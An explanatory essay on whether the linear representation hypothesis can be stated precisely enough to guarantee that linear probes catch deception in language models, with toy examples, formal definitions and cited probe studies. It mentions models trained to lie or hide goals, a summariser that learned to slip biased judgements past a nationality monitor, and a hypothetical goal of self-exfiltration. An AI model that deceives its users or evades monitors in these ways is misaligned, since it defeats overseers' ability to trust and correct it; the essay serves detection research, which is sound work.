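# Stating a linear representation hypothesis precisely enough to guarantee the detection of deception

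## Linear probes, the representation hypothesis and what a guarantee requires

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, usually to test whether they contain some piece of information. Several groups have trained probes to flag deceptive responses from language models. Researchers usually expect such probes to work because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, a family of claims that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of their activations. A probe that detects deception in a laboratory test may still miss it in use, and ruling this out requires an assumption about how the model represents deception. The hypothesis could serve as that assumption, but only if it is stated much more precisely than in the version that became popular.

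### From activations to a detector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, the *activations*, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Detectors usually average these lists over the response or pick one token's list. Let x be a text, consisting of a prompt and the model's response, and let h(x) be the resulting list at one chosen layer. This list has d entries, typically thousands, so h(x) is a point in d-dimensional space. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to a human reader.

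A *readout* is a linear function of the activations, w·h(x) + b. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the readout measures how far along that direction a point lies. A linear probe is a readout with weights fitted to labelled examples.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a model has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and that we have four honest and four deceptive responses:

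| Response | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Readout 0.3h₁ + 0.1h₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 2) | −0.3 |
| Honest | (1, 1) | −0.1 |
| Honest | (1, 3) | 0.1 |
| Honest | (2, 2) | 0.3 |
| Deceptive | (3, 4) | 0.8 |
| Deceptive | (4, 2) | 0.9 |
| Deceptive | (4, 3) | 1.0 |
| Deceptive | (5, 3) | 1.3 |

The honest points average (1, 2) and the deceptive points average (4, 3). The simplest way to choose a direction is to subtract the honest average from the deceptive one, which gives (3, 1). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes this method, under the name "mass-mean probe", in its comparison of detector designs. Dividing (3, 1) by 10 and setting b to −0.5 makes the readout 0 at the honest average and 1 at the deceptive average, so it estimates a *target* y(x) that equals 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one.

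A threshold turns the estimate into a verdict. If the detector flags every response that scores 0.5 or more, it sorts all eight correctly.

Suppose the model produces a ninth response, with activations (1, 5), that is deceptive in a way the first eight were not. It scores 0.3, which is below the threshold, so it passes as honest. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it, but the honest response at (2, 2) has the same score, so no threshold on this readout separates the two. The readout h₁ + h₂, with a threshold of 5, classifies all nine correctly. Some linear readout therefore recovers deception in this toy model, a property we can call *linear accessibility*, but the eight training examples did not single out the right readout.

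A detector's *miss rate* is the share of deceptive responses it classifies as honest, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest responses it flags as deceptive. On the nine responses, the first readout with a threshold of 0.5 has a miss rate of one in five and no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the miss rate to zero but raises the false-alarm rate to one in four. A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every response has a miss rate of zero.

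Developers often set the threshold using ordinary conversations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) sets it so that 1% of routine assistant answers trigger an alarm. This step is easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025, they found that the released code computed the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. Correcting the threshold alone reduced the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

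### What the target is

These rates are undefined until we decide which responses get y = 1. Here, a model *lies* when it asserts something it believes to be false. A model does not lie if it repeats an outdated fact it still believes, or if it calls the sky green because developers trained it to and the training changed what it believes about the sky. "Believes" need not imply anything about inner experience. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

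A model can deceive without lying. Smith and his co-authors discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Smith and his co-authors leave open whether this behaviour is strategic or closer to a reflex. Such a summary need not contain any false statements. If it contains none, a perfect lie detector would correctly give it a score of 0, and anyone relying on that detector to catch deception would miss this case.

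Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to reach some outcome. They treat stating known falsehoods as the wider class, because a model playing a fictional character says false things without trying to mislead anyone. Treating deception as the wider class also makes sense, because some deceptions contain no lie. Since some lies mislead nobody, neither class contains the other, and a readout that tracks one may be wrong about the other.

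### The weak hope and the strong hope

How good a lie detector has to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish two hopes. Under the *weak hope*, the detector is one auditing tool among several, and a moderate signal is enough, even if the detector responds to something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the *strong hope*, the detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model cooperates. Their example is the claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

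The two hopes differ more than they seem to, because the weak hope depends mostly on alarms and the strong hope on their absence. Suppose a detector catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. An alarm multiplies the odds that the response is a lie by 73, which is enough reason to investigate. But if an auditor asks the model whether it has the goal, the model answers no, and the detector raises no alarm, the odds of a lie fall only to about 0.27 times their earlier value. An auditor who started at even odds still has a 21% chance of being lied to. Reducing that chance below 5% would require a miss rate below about 5.2% on this kind of answer from this model, not just on average across a benchmark.

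Measurements on known cases can be enough for the weak hope, because a detector that has found real problems before is worth running. The strong hope needs a premise that extends those measurements to responses nobody can label. For a linear readout, the natural candidate is a claim about how the model represents deception, so only the strong hope needs the linear representation hypothesis. Other premises might also serve, such as the claim that testers had attacked the detector harder than deployment ever would. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach of current methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team worries that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as more of its thinking goes unverbalised. Lindsey adds that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors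 that inspect activations directly.

### The statement of 2022 and what it leaves open

Cognitive scientists used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 1976 for the idea that people place numbers along a mental line. Its current meaning comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The paper illustrates this with a set of word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In the paper's notation, if features 1, 2 and so on have strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so the features themselves may depend on the input in complicated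 ways.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 2 papers that use the term from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify choosing linear tools, without testing it on the concept or layer they study.

The claim that "features are directions" cannot give a miss rate for a deception probe, because it doesn't specify what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues say they have no settled definition, and they note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The survey gives an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but on the same network and board, probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about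 to move, reached 99%. If a deception probe fails, a believer in the hypothesis can always say that "deceptive" was not the model's own feature and that some neighbouring concept was. That may be true, but a hypothesis that can explain away any failed probe cannot support a guarantee.

The slogan also doesn't specify an allowed error or a set of inputs, and without them it is almost trivially true. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew random pairs of numbers, scrambled them with a fixed random transformation and fed the result into a small untrained network. Once this network had about 100 output features, a linear readout recovered both original numbers almost perfectly, just as it did from a trained network. But at 1,024 features, the original numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's features,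 compared with 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. In networks of small or moderate width, readouts from untrained features also generalized less well than readouts from trained features to inputs outside the range used to fit them.

This result does not show that deception probes will also succeed automatically. The theorem behind it covers only targets that the random features can approximate in the limit, and nobody has shown that deception is such a target. The experiments also used toy data and vision models. The result does, however, affect what we can infer from a successful deception probe. The probe may work on its test inputs because the model has a clear deception direction, or because a rich, entangled set of features happens to allow a good fit on those inputs. How well the probe is likely to work on new inputs depends on which explanation is correct.

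Another gap would remain even if everyone agreed on the features. The 2022 formula describes how features combine into activations, but a detector has to recover one feature from the activations. Applying a linear readout w to the sum gives x₁(w·W₁) + x₂(w·W₂) + … + b, in which every active feature other than the target can contribute an error. A detector needs the target feature to be linearly accessible, and the existence of feature directions does not guarantee this.

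### The shape of a conditional guarantee

A guarantee about a detector uses a hypothesis and a measurement to prove a *soundness bound*, which is an upper limit on the miss rate. For an example from the toy model, we can treat the eight responses in the table as the test.

- **Hypothesis:** for this model, on every response in deployment, the gap between readout and target is at most 1.5 times the largest gap in the test.
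- **Measurement:** the largest gap in the test was 0.3.
- **Bound:** the gap in deployment is at most 0.45, so every deceptive response scores at least 0.55. That is above the threshold of 0.5, and the miss rate is zero.

By the same reasoning, no honest response scores above 0.45, so there are no false alarms either. Without the hypothesis, the measurement describes only eight responses. If the hypothesis holds but the measured gap is 0.4, the limit becomes 0.6, and a deceptive response can score 0.4 and pass. The response at (1, 5) has a gap of 0.7. If the model can produce it, the hypothesis is false and the guarantee no longer holds, although the derivation is still valid.

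Cooney and colleagues sketch an argument of the same form for real systems. They start from a detector's measured miss rate and add assumptions about how that rate transfers to deployment. The goal is to show, for example, that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. They do not think anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence, in large part because of the transfer assumptions.

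Such an assumption does not follow from the concept of deception. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of answers stored under scrambled codes. Some of the answers would deceive people, but the codes would presumably contain no pattern that a classifier could use to identify those answers. Language models are not lookup tables, but the example shows that the hypothesis is a factual claim about particular systems and can be false.

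To support a guarantee, the hypothesis has to specify details that the slogan leaves out. It has to name the *concept*, which could be lies, strategic deception, or a list of narrower types that together cover whatever the safety argument is about. It has to state how much *error* it tolerates and whether that limit applies to every response or only on average, since the average error can be small even when a few errors are very large. It has to say which *inputs* the limit holds for, because the responses that matter most are ones that no test set contained. Lee and colleagues similarly propose that any such claim specify a model, a layer, a feature, a distribution of inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance.

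Finally, the hypothesis must specify which models it covers. According to the survey, physicists can gather evidence for years about a universe that doesn't suddenly change. A language model's developer, however, can replace it within months. The new model has new activations, and measurements of the old model's activations establish nothing about them unless the hypothesis covers both models.

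## The logical form of the hypothesis

Two formal definitions from 2026 supply most of what the slogan leaves out. Each concerns one model and one concept, and requires a linear readout to come close to the target. They measure closeness differently, and under one of them a readout that misses every lie can still count as accurate.

### Average error and worst-case error

In the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, a model represents a concept linearly at a given layer, for a distribution D of inputs, a loss (a rule that scores how wrong an estimate is) and a tolerance ε, if:

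> there are w and b such that the average loss of w·h(x) + b against y(x), over inputs x from D, is at most ε.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a set S of inputs instead of a distribution. A linear readout recovers the concept on S if:

> there is a w such that |w·h(x) − y(x)| < ε for every x in S.

They leave out the constant b and show that restoring it makes little difference to their theorems. The toy guarantee had this worst-case form, since it limited the gap to at most 0.45 on every response.

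Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. A readout with w = 0 and b = 0 ignores the activations and gives every response a score of 0. It is wrong about one response in 1,000, so it meets the average condition at any tolerance of 0.001 or more, despite a miss rate of 100%. The worst-case condition excludes it at every tolerance below 1, because its gap on each deceptive response is 1. Choosing a D that is half deceptive and half honest also excludes it, since an average loss of 0.001 then limits the miss rate to 0.002. But a readout can still miss every instance of a rare kind of deception without raising the average loss much.

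The worst-case condition is looser in other respects. A readout with a gap of 0.4 on every response satisfies it at ε = 0.45 and makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but its average absolute error of 0.4 would exceed a tolerance of 0.1. The worst-case condition also does not limit the gap on inputs outside S, whereas an average over D weights each kind of input by its frequency in D.

If we allow a constant b, the worst-case condition at ε = 0.5 amounts to perfect linear separation of the deceptive responses in a finite set S from the honest ones. Suppose some readout and threshold separate them. We can shift the scores until the threshold is 0.5, then shrink them towards 0.5 until they all lie between −0.5 and 1.5. This changes no verdicts and brings every gap below 0.5. Choosing a smaller ε adds a safety margin.

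Garg and colleagues treat a concept as a function y(x) of the text x alone, which exists whether or not any model represents it. This works for "mentions a dog" but not for "is a lie", which depends on what the model believes. A claim about many models must therefore allow both y(x) and the activations to differ between models.

### A direction is not yet a readout

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear accessibility from *linear representation*, their name for the 2022 formula in which h(x) is a weighted sum of fixed concept vectors. Representation does not imply accessibility. A counterexample is a layer with two activations and three concepts, at most one of which is active in any response.

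| Active concept | Activations (h₁, h₂) | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Fiction | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Quotation | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Deception | (1, 1) | 1 |

Every concept has its own direction, so linear representation holds exactly. But deception, at (1, 1), is the midpoint of the points for fiction and quotation, (2, 0) and (0, 2), and any linear readout gives a midpoint the average of the scores at the two ends. If fiction and quotation both score below the threshold, deception does too. The product h₁ × h₂ picks out deception perfectly, but it is not a linear function of the activations.

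Exact midpoints are unlikely in a layer with thousands of dimensions, but crowding can cause milder versions of the same problem. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts need more dimensions than non-linear ones as more concepts become active at once.

A trained network can also hold information that a linear readout can't recover. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with a non-linear output network to do division modulo 97. The output network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. They also prove that any concept a transformer reads out through a linear step must occupy the same subspace in every context. The proof assumes linear decodability, so it can't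 establish that deception is linearly accessible.

Accessibility doesn't require representation either. If h₁ equals 1 for deceptive responses and 0 for honest ones, and h₂ is a highly nonlinear function of everything else, then h₁ detects deception perfectly even though the activations are not a sum of concept vectors. A guarantee therefore needs to assume only accessibility.

The distinction affects how we should choose a probe. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with the concepts "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on their example, suppose a cat adds (1, 0) to the activations and happiness adds (1, 1). The readout h₁ − h₂ gives 1 for a cat and 0 for happiness, so it recovers "cat" perfectly, although it points in a different direction from the cat vector. Reading along the cat vector gives 1 for both. If happiness is equally common in texts with and without cats, the difference between the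 two groups' average activations is the cat vector, so a mass-mean probe, which uses that difference as its direction, gives the worse readout. Garg and colleagues also construct more extreme cases, in which the vector that writes a concept and the vector that reads it are almost perpendicular.

### One readout, some readout, or a way to find one

Both definitions apply to one fixed model. To cover many models, we have to decide where "for every model" goes in the sentence:

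| Form | Claim |
|---|---|
| Universal readout | There is one readout that works for every model. |
| Existence | For every model, there is some readout that works. |
| Procedure | There is a procedure that, given any model, produces a readout that works. |

A universal readout would be the most convenient kind, because an auditor could fit it once and use it everywhere, but no readout can work for all models. The order in which a network lists its activations is arbitrary, so an engineer can swap two positions throughout the network, move the matching weights with them, and get a model with identical outputs. In the toy model from earlier, swapping h₁ and h₂ turns the honest response at (1, 3) into (3, 1) and the deceptive one at (4, 2) into (2, 4). The old readout, 0.3h₁ + 0.1h₂ − 0.5, now gives 0.5 for both, so no threshold can separate them. A shared readout is plausible only for a family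 of closely related models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned variants.

We get the existence form by asserting Lee and colleagues' definition for each model in turn. It still holds after the swap, because the readout can change with the model. But it implies only that a good readout exists, without identifying one for an auditor to use. Labelled responses may not be enough to identify it either. Suppose a layer has 5,000 activations, so that a readout has 5,001 adjustable numbers, and the auditor has 3,000 labelled responses. For almost any new response, one readout matches all 3,000 labels exactly and gives the new response a 0, while another also matches them all and gives it a 1.

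The procedure form closes this gap, provided that an auditor can carry out the procedure. If every model has a good readout, then some function assigns one to each model. The procedure form therefore adds content only by requiring that the auditor can compute such a function with the available resources, such as the model's weights, a limited computing budget, and labelled examples of the kinds of lie that somebody knows how to produce.

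Cooney and colleagues tested claims of this kind. They applied the same recipes separately to each model, including 13 models they had trained to hide something. One recipe trained a probe on true and false facts. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.85 when a prompt told the underlying models to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. Another recipe probed the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", and its accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The search for the best detector included small non-linear classifiers as well as linear ones.

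These results are evidence against the recipes but almost no evidence against the existence claim, because a better readout of the same activations could exist. The threshold was also part of the problem. The true-and-false-facts probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so its scores contained some information that was lost when they were converted to verdicts.

If a perfect linear separator exists, an auditor with enough labelled responses from deployment could find a nearly perfect one. By a standard result in learning theory, any linear separator that fits a random sample of roughly d/ε responses, where d is the number of activations, is with high probability wrong on at most a share ε of new responses from the same source. This ignores constants and logarithmic factors. With 5,000 activations and an error of 1%, the sample would need about half a million labelled responses.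 A large share of them would have to be deceptive, since otherwise the 1% could contain all the lies. Nobody has such a sample, and an auditor who could label deployment responses at that scale would already have a way to detect deception.

### Knowledge assumptions in cryptography

Cryptographers have long used claims with the same order of quantifiers as the existence form. A *knowledge assumption* is the claim that for every efficient program that succeeds at a certain task, there is an efficient *extractor* that can recover the secret the program must have used.

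In a typical example, someone publishes two numbers, g and g^α, in a setting where working out exponents is infeasible, and keeps α secret. The task is to produce a pair (C, C^α). The only known method is to pick a number c and raise both published numbers to the power c. The assumption is that every program that succeeds has an extractor that outputs c from the program's inputs and random choices. The extractor may differ from program to program, just as the readout may differ from model to model, and both use information from inside the system.

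In a cryptographic proof of knowledge, it is enough for the extractor to exist because nobody ever runs it. It is used only in a proof by contradiction. If a prover could convince a verifier without knowing the secret, then the prover and its extractor together would solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, so no such prover exists. No comparable argument supports a deception detector. If a model has a perfect readout that nobody has discovered, it can still deceive people undetected, and no contradiction follows.

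Extraction can also be checked, because anyone who receives c can compute g^c and see whether it equals C. An auditor with two readouts that disagree about a response has no such test, and in the cases that matter most there is no independent label either. A good deception readout may therefore be hard to recognise as well as hard to find, whereas a cryptographer's extractor would be easy to recognise even if it were hard to find.

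### Deception implies signal

Both formal definitions limit errors in both directions, but a soundness bound needs only one. For a threshold t, the miss rate on S is zero if:

> for every x in S, if y(x) = 1, then w·h(x) + b ≥ t.

To guarantee detection, deception has to imply the signal. The converse, that the signal implies deception, determines the false-alarm rate. We can give each direction its own tolerance, so that deceptive responses score at least 1 − ε₁ and honest ones score at most ε₀. If we flag every response that scores at least t, we miss no deceptive responses when 1 − ε₁ ≥ t, whatever the value of ε₀, and we flag no honest ones when ε₀ < t.

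A detector that flags everything also satisfies this implication, so we still need a limit on false alarms. We can calculate that limit in deployment without labeling any responses, so it doesn't have to be part of the hypothesis. Let r be the share of all responses that the detector flags, and p the share that are deceptive. Flagged honest responses make up at most r of the total, and honest responses make up 1 − p, so the false-alarm rate is at most r/(1 − p). If the detector flags 1% of responses and at most 10% are deceptive, the false-alarm rate is at most about 1.1%. We can't limit the miss rate this way, because the missed responses are mixed in with everything else the detector passed, so the hypothesis has to provide the guarantee against misses.

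This also means the signal can be broader than deception. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to interrogation, which works, to the extent it does, because people are often more stressed when they lie. They suggest that a feature that separates true statements from false ones, regardless of who made them, would be a useful input to a lie detector. Such a feature would also respond to fiction, which would cause false alarms but no missed deceptions.

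In *Interpretability*, a page of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explicitly raises this implication as a research question. It asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that a transformative AI system would have to use in order to behave in ways we would call deceptive. A positive answer would be a necessity claim, meaning that deceptive behaviour could not occur without the mechanism, though the mechanism might also run during honest behaviour. The claim would cover everything such a system could do, not only what it did in tests. Guaranteeing detection would also require a second implication, from the mechanism to a linear readout, because a mechanism could be necessary for lying and still leave no trace that such a readout can pick up.

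The plausibility of the first link depends on what we count as deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. That looks like deception, but nothing inside the system selects the concealment for its effect on anyone. If behaviour alone defines deception, this system refutes the necessity claim. Shkolnikov instead reserves "deceit" for outputs that misrepresent what the system knows, with the intent to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. Deceit in this sense almost certainly requires a mechanism of some kind, but a guarantee of detecting it would not cover harmful falsehoods that come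 about in other ways.

Even when a model deceives intentionally, different instances of deception need not share a mechanism. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may contain no "discovered attack" feature, because it finds each such move through a fresh search of possible continuations. Strategic deception could emerge from a model's computation in the same way. They think this exact mechanism is not very plausible for language models, but they see some similarity to models that reason in activations instead of words. For simpler, more reflexive kinds of deception, they expect by default that models will use separate mechanisms for separate cases.

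Random sampling creates a further difficulty, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and software then usually picks one at random. Suppose that a model gives 98% to a truthful "yes" and 2% to a false "no". The activations just before the pick are the same whichever word is chosen, so any detector that reads only those activations, linear or not, has to classify both answers the same way. Shkolnikov would not call the false answer a preference of the model. If it still counts as deception, the detector has to read activations from after the word is chosen, when the model is processing it as part of the text. The hypothesis therefore has to specify the position in the text, as well as the layer, where the detector reads activations.

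### Whether the model must use the signal

Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. The *formation* claim, given above, is that a readout can recover the concept from the activations. The *use* claim is that the model's later computation relies on that representation, so that editing it changes the output in the corresponding way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe decodes with high accuracy.

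A probe can read a feature from a model's activations along a direction that the model barely uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. To test whether the model used a probe's direction, they replaced the component of one person's activations along that direction with the value from someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's prediction moved towards that decade. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced it to 7.1, and a direction optimised for the edit itself reduced it to 6.4. The least-squares probe pointed 85° away from that optimised direction, although it had the lowest error of the three at reading birth years from the data used to fit it.

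The explanation is a short formula. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently of one another, the weight on each direction is

> (covariance with the target) / (variance + penalty).

Without a penalty, even an accidental covariance produces an enormous weight in directions where the activations barely vary. On new names, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's went from 0.27 to 0.28. Inert probes don't always show such a rise in error. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the least-squares probe was just as inert, but its error on held-out sequences was less than a tenth of the penalised probe's.

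In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a case closer to deception. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and studied a truth probe on its activations. They decomposed the activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

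The soundness bound doesn't require the model to use the representation. If every deceptive response in deployment scores above the threshold, the miss rate is zero, whether the readout tracks a cause of the deception or a side effect of it. Smith and colleagues accept either in their easiest case for a detector. Adding a use requirement can also worsen the tolerance, because it rules out some readouts, possibly including the most accurate one.

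The model's use of the signal matters more as evidence that the link between deception and the signal will hold on new inputs. Further training could remove a signal that is only a by-product without reducing the model's ability to deceive, whereas removing a signal the model needs for deception would also remove the deception. But the claim that the model needs the signal to deceive is much stronger than the claim that it uses the signal. Suppose a model has two separate routes to deception, and that 70% of its deceptive responses depend on the first and 30% on the second. A readout that tracks the first route easily passes the test for use, since switching that route off makes 70% of the deceptive responses honest, but it misses the other 30%.

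The relevant test of the guarantee is to remove the signal and look for deception that remains. The results of Tiwari and colleagues are not encouraging. Intervening on even the most effective set of shared features they report left 73% of the answers unchanged. Most of the answers that did change went from True to False, regardless of which was correct, so the model did not become more honest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a search for internal components whose suppression reliably prevents lies on inputs that normally produce them. This is the right kind of evidence for necessity, but it covers only the lies that the researchers knew how to elicit, and a second route to deception would show up only on inputs that trigger it.

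## Every concept, or only those that bear on deception

Each definition above concerns a single concept, whereas the slogan "features are directions" is about features in general. A guarantee therefore requires deciding which concepts its hypothesis covers. It could cover every concept that a network uses, some unspecified share of them, or a short list of concepts that deception has to involve.

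### All features or some features

In August 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a strong and a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong form, a network represents every feature it uses as a linear direction, while in the weak form it represents some features that way. Lee and colleagues build on this distinction.

The strong form would simplify a safety argument, because any feature involved in deception would have a direction without anyone having to test for it. But researchers have found exceptions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Any pair of separate features, such as a city's latitude and longitude, also takes up two dimensions, so the researchers call a feature irreducible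 only if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The weekday circle comes closer to meeting this definition than typical clusters of features do. Experiments that edited the activations also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to count forward from one day to another.

The circle still lies in a flat plane, and Engels and colleagues accept the word "linear" in that sense. How well a linear readout works on the circle depends on the concept. Suppose the seven days sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and a readout measures how far each lies in Tuesday's direction. Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. If we adjust the readout's weights and constant to bring the scores as close as possible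 to 1 for Tuesday and 0 for the rest, the largest error is about 0.40. "Tuesday" is therefore linearly accessible at any tolerance above that. "Monday or Thursday" is not accessible in this plane at all, because the straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the one from Tuesday to Friday, and the score at the crossing point would have to be both above and below the threshold.

This calculation assumes that the days are seven separate points. If they formed a continuous ring, some points would lie arbitrarily close to Tuesday, leaving no margin. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found evidence for separate points in Llama 3.1 8B. When the activations were pushed around the circle at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were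 44 to 60 degrees apart. In ordinary web text, however, the preceding words shifted all seven days together, enough to scatter a single weekday by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Neighbouring days are only 0.90 of a radius apart, so a readout confined to this plane would often confuse them.

Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, provide a more serious counterexample. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes "onion" representations, in which a network stores several concepts, including token position, in the same subspace by giving each one a different order of magnitude. For example, suppose a single activation equals 10A + B, where A and B are each +1 or −1. Its possible values are −11, −9, 9 and 11. A threshold at 0 recovers A, but no threshold recovers B, because B alternates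 between −1 and +1 across those four values. A short program could still recover B by first working out A and then subtracting 10A.

The strong form is therefore false as a claim about neural networks in general. The weak form, that some concepts are represented linearly, is true. A single linear feature is enough to establish it, and researchers have found many, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But deception may not be one of these concepts, so the weak form gives no reason to expect a deception probe to succeed, and a failed probe would not refute it. Evidence about one concept does not always carry over to a similar concept in the same model. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, but none between companies and their chief executives. The country-capital pairs had appeared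 together much more often in the training data.

A claim about one named concept avoids both problems. "Deception is linearly accessible at this layer of this model, on these inputs, within this tolerance" is exactly the premise that a soundness bound needs, and it could be false. An honest response whose activations lie midway between those of two deceptive responses would refute it. In practice, refuting it usually takes more labelled responses than the layer has dimensions, because some linear readout fits almost any smaller set.

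### How the choice of concept decides the verdict

A test of the wrong concept can make a perfectly linear representation look non-linear. The standard example is OthelloGPT, the network trained on Othello games mentioned earlier. It has eight layers with 512 activations each, and it learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the test with the pieces labelled differently:

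| Probe | Labels for each square | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each turn would score 61.8%. The 75% in the first row is roughly what a probe would score if it found every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are full, so such a probe would be right about the empty squares and about half of the full ones.

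*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which pieces belong to the player about to move. The network therefore doesn't need colour, though we can still work it out from ownership and turn. Let m be +1 for a piece of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A piece is black when m × t = 1, so the black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0), so no linear readout of m and t can separate them, but a non-linear probe can do so by multiplying m and t.

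Lies can have the same structure. For a yes-or-no question, let s be +1 if the model says yes and −1 if it says no, and let b be +1 if it believes the answer is yes and −1 otherwise. The answer is a lie when s × b = −1. If a layer represents s and b along separate directions and holds nothing else relevant, then "is a lie" is not linearly accessible, even though s and b are. An auditor with a readout for b can still detect the lie by taking s from the transcript and multiplying the two outside the network. A guarantee for such a layer could therefore rely on a linear representation of the model's belief, but not on one of lying.

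### Three candidates for the concept

A deception guarantee could name the model's belief about each of a list of propositions, a general signal that means "I am saying something false", or an intent to mislead. Even a perfect readout would leave some cases undetected:

| Response | Listed beliefs | "I am saying something false" | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculated lie about a listed subject | Caught | Caught | Caught |
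| A calculated lie about a subject nobody listed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A known falsehood on a listed subject, repeated from trained habit with no aim and no check against belief | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| True facts selected to leave a false impression | Missed | Missed | Caught |

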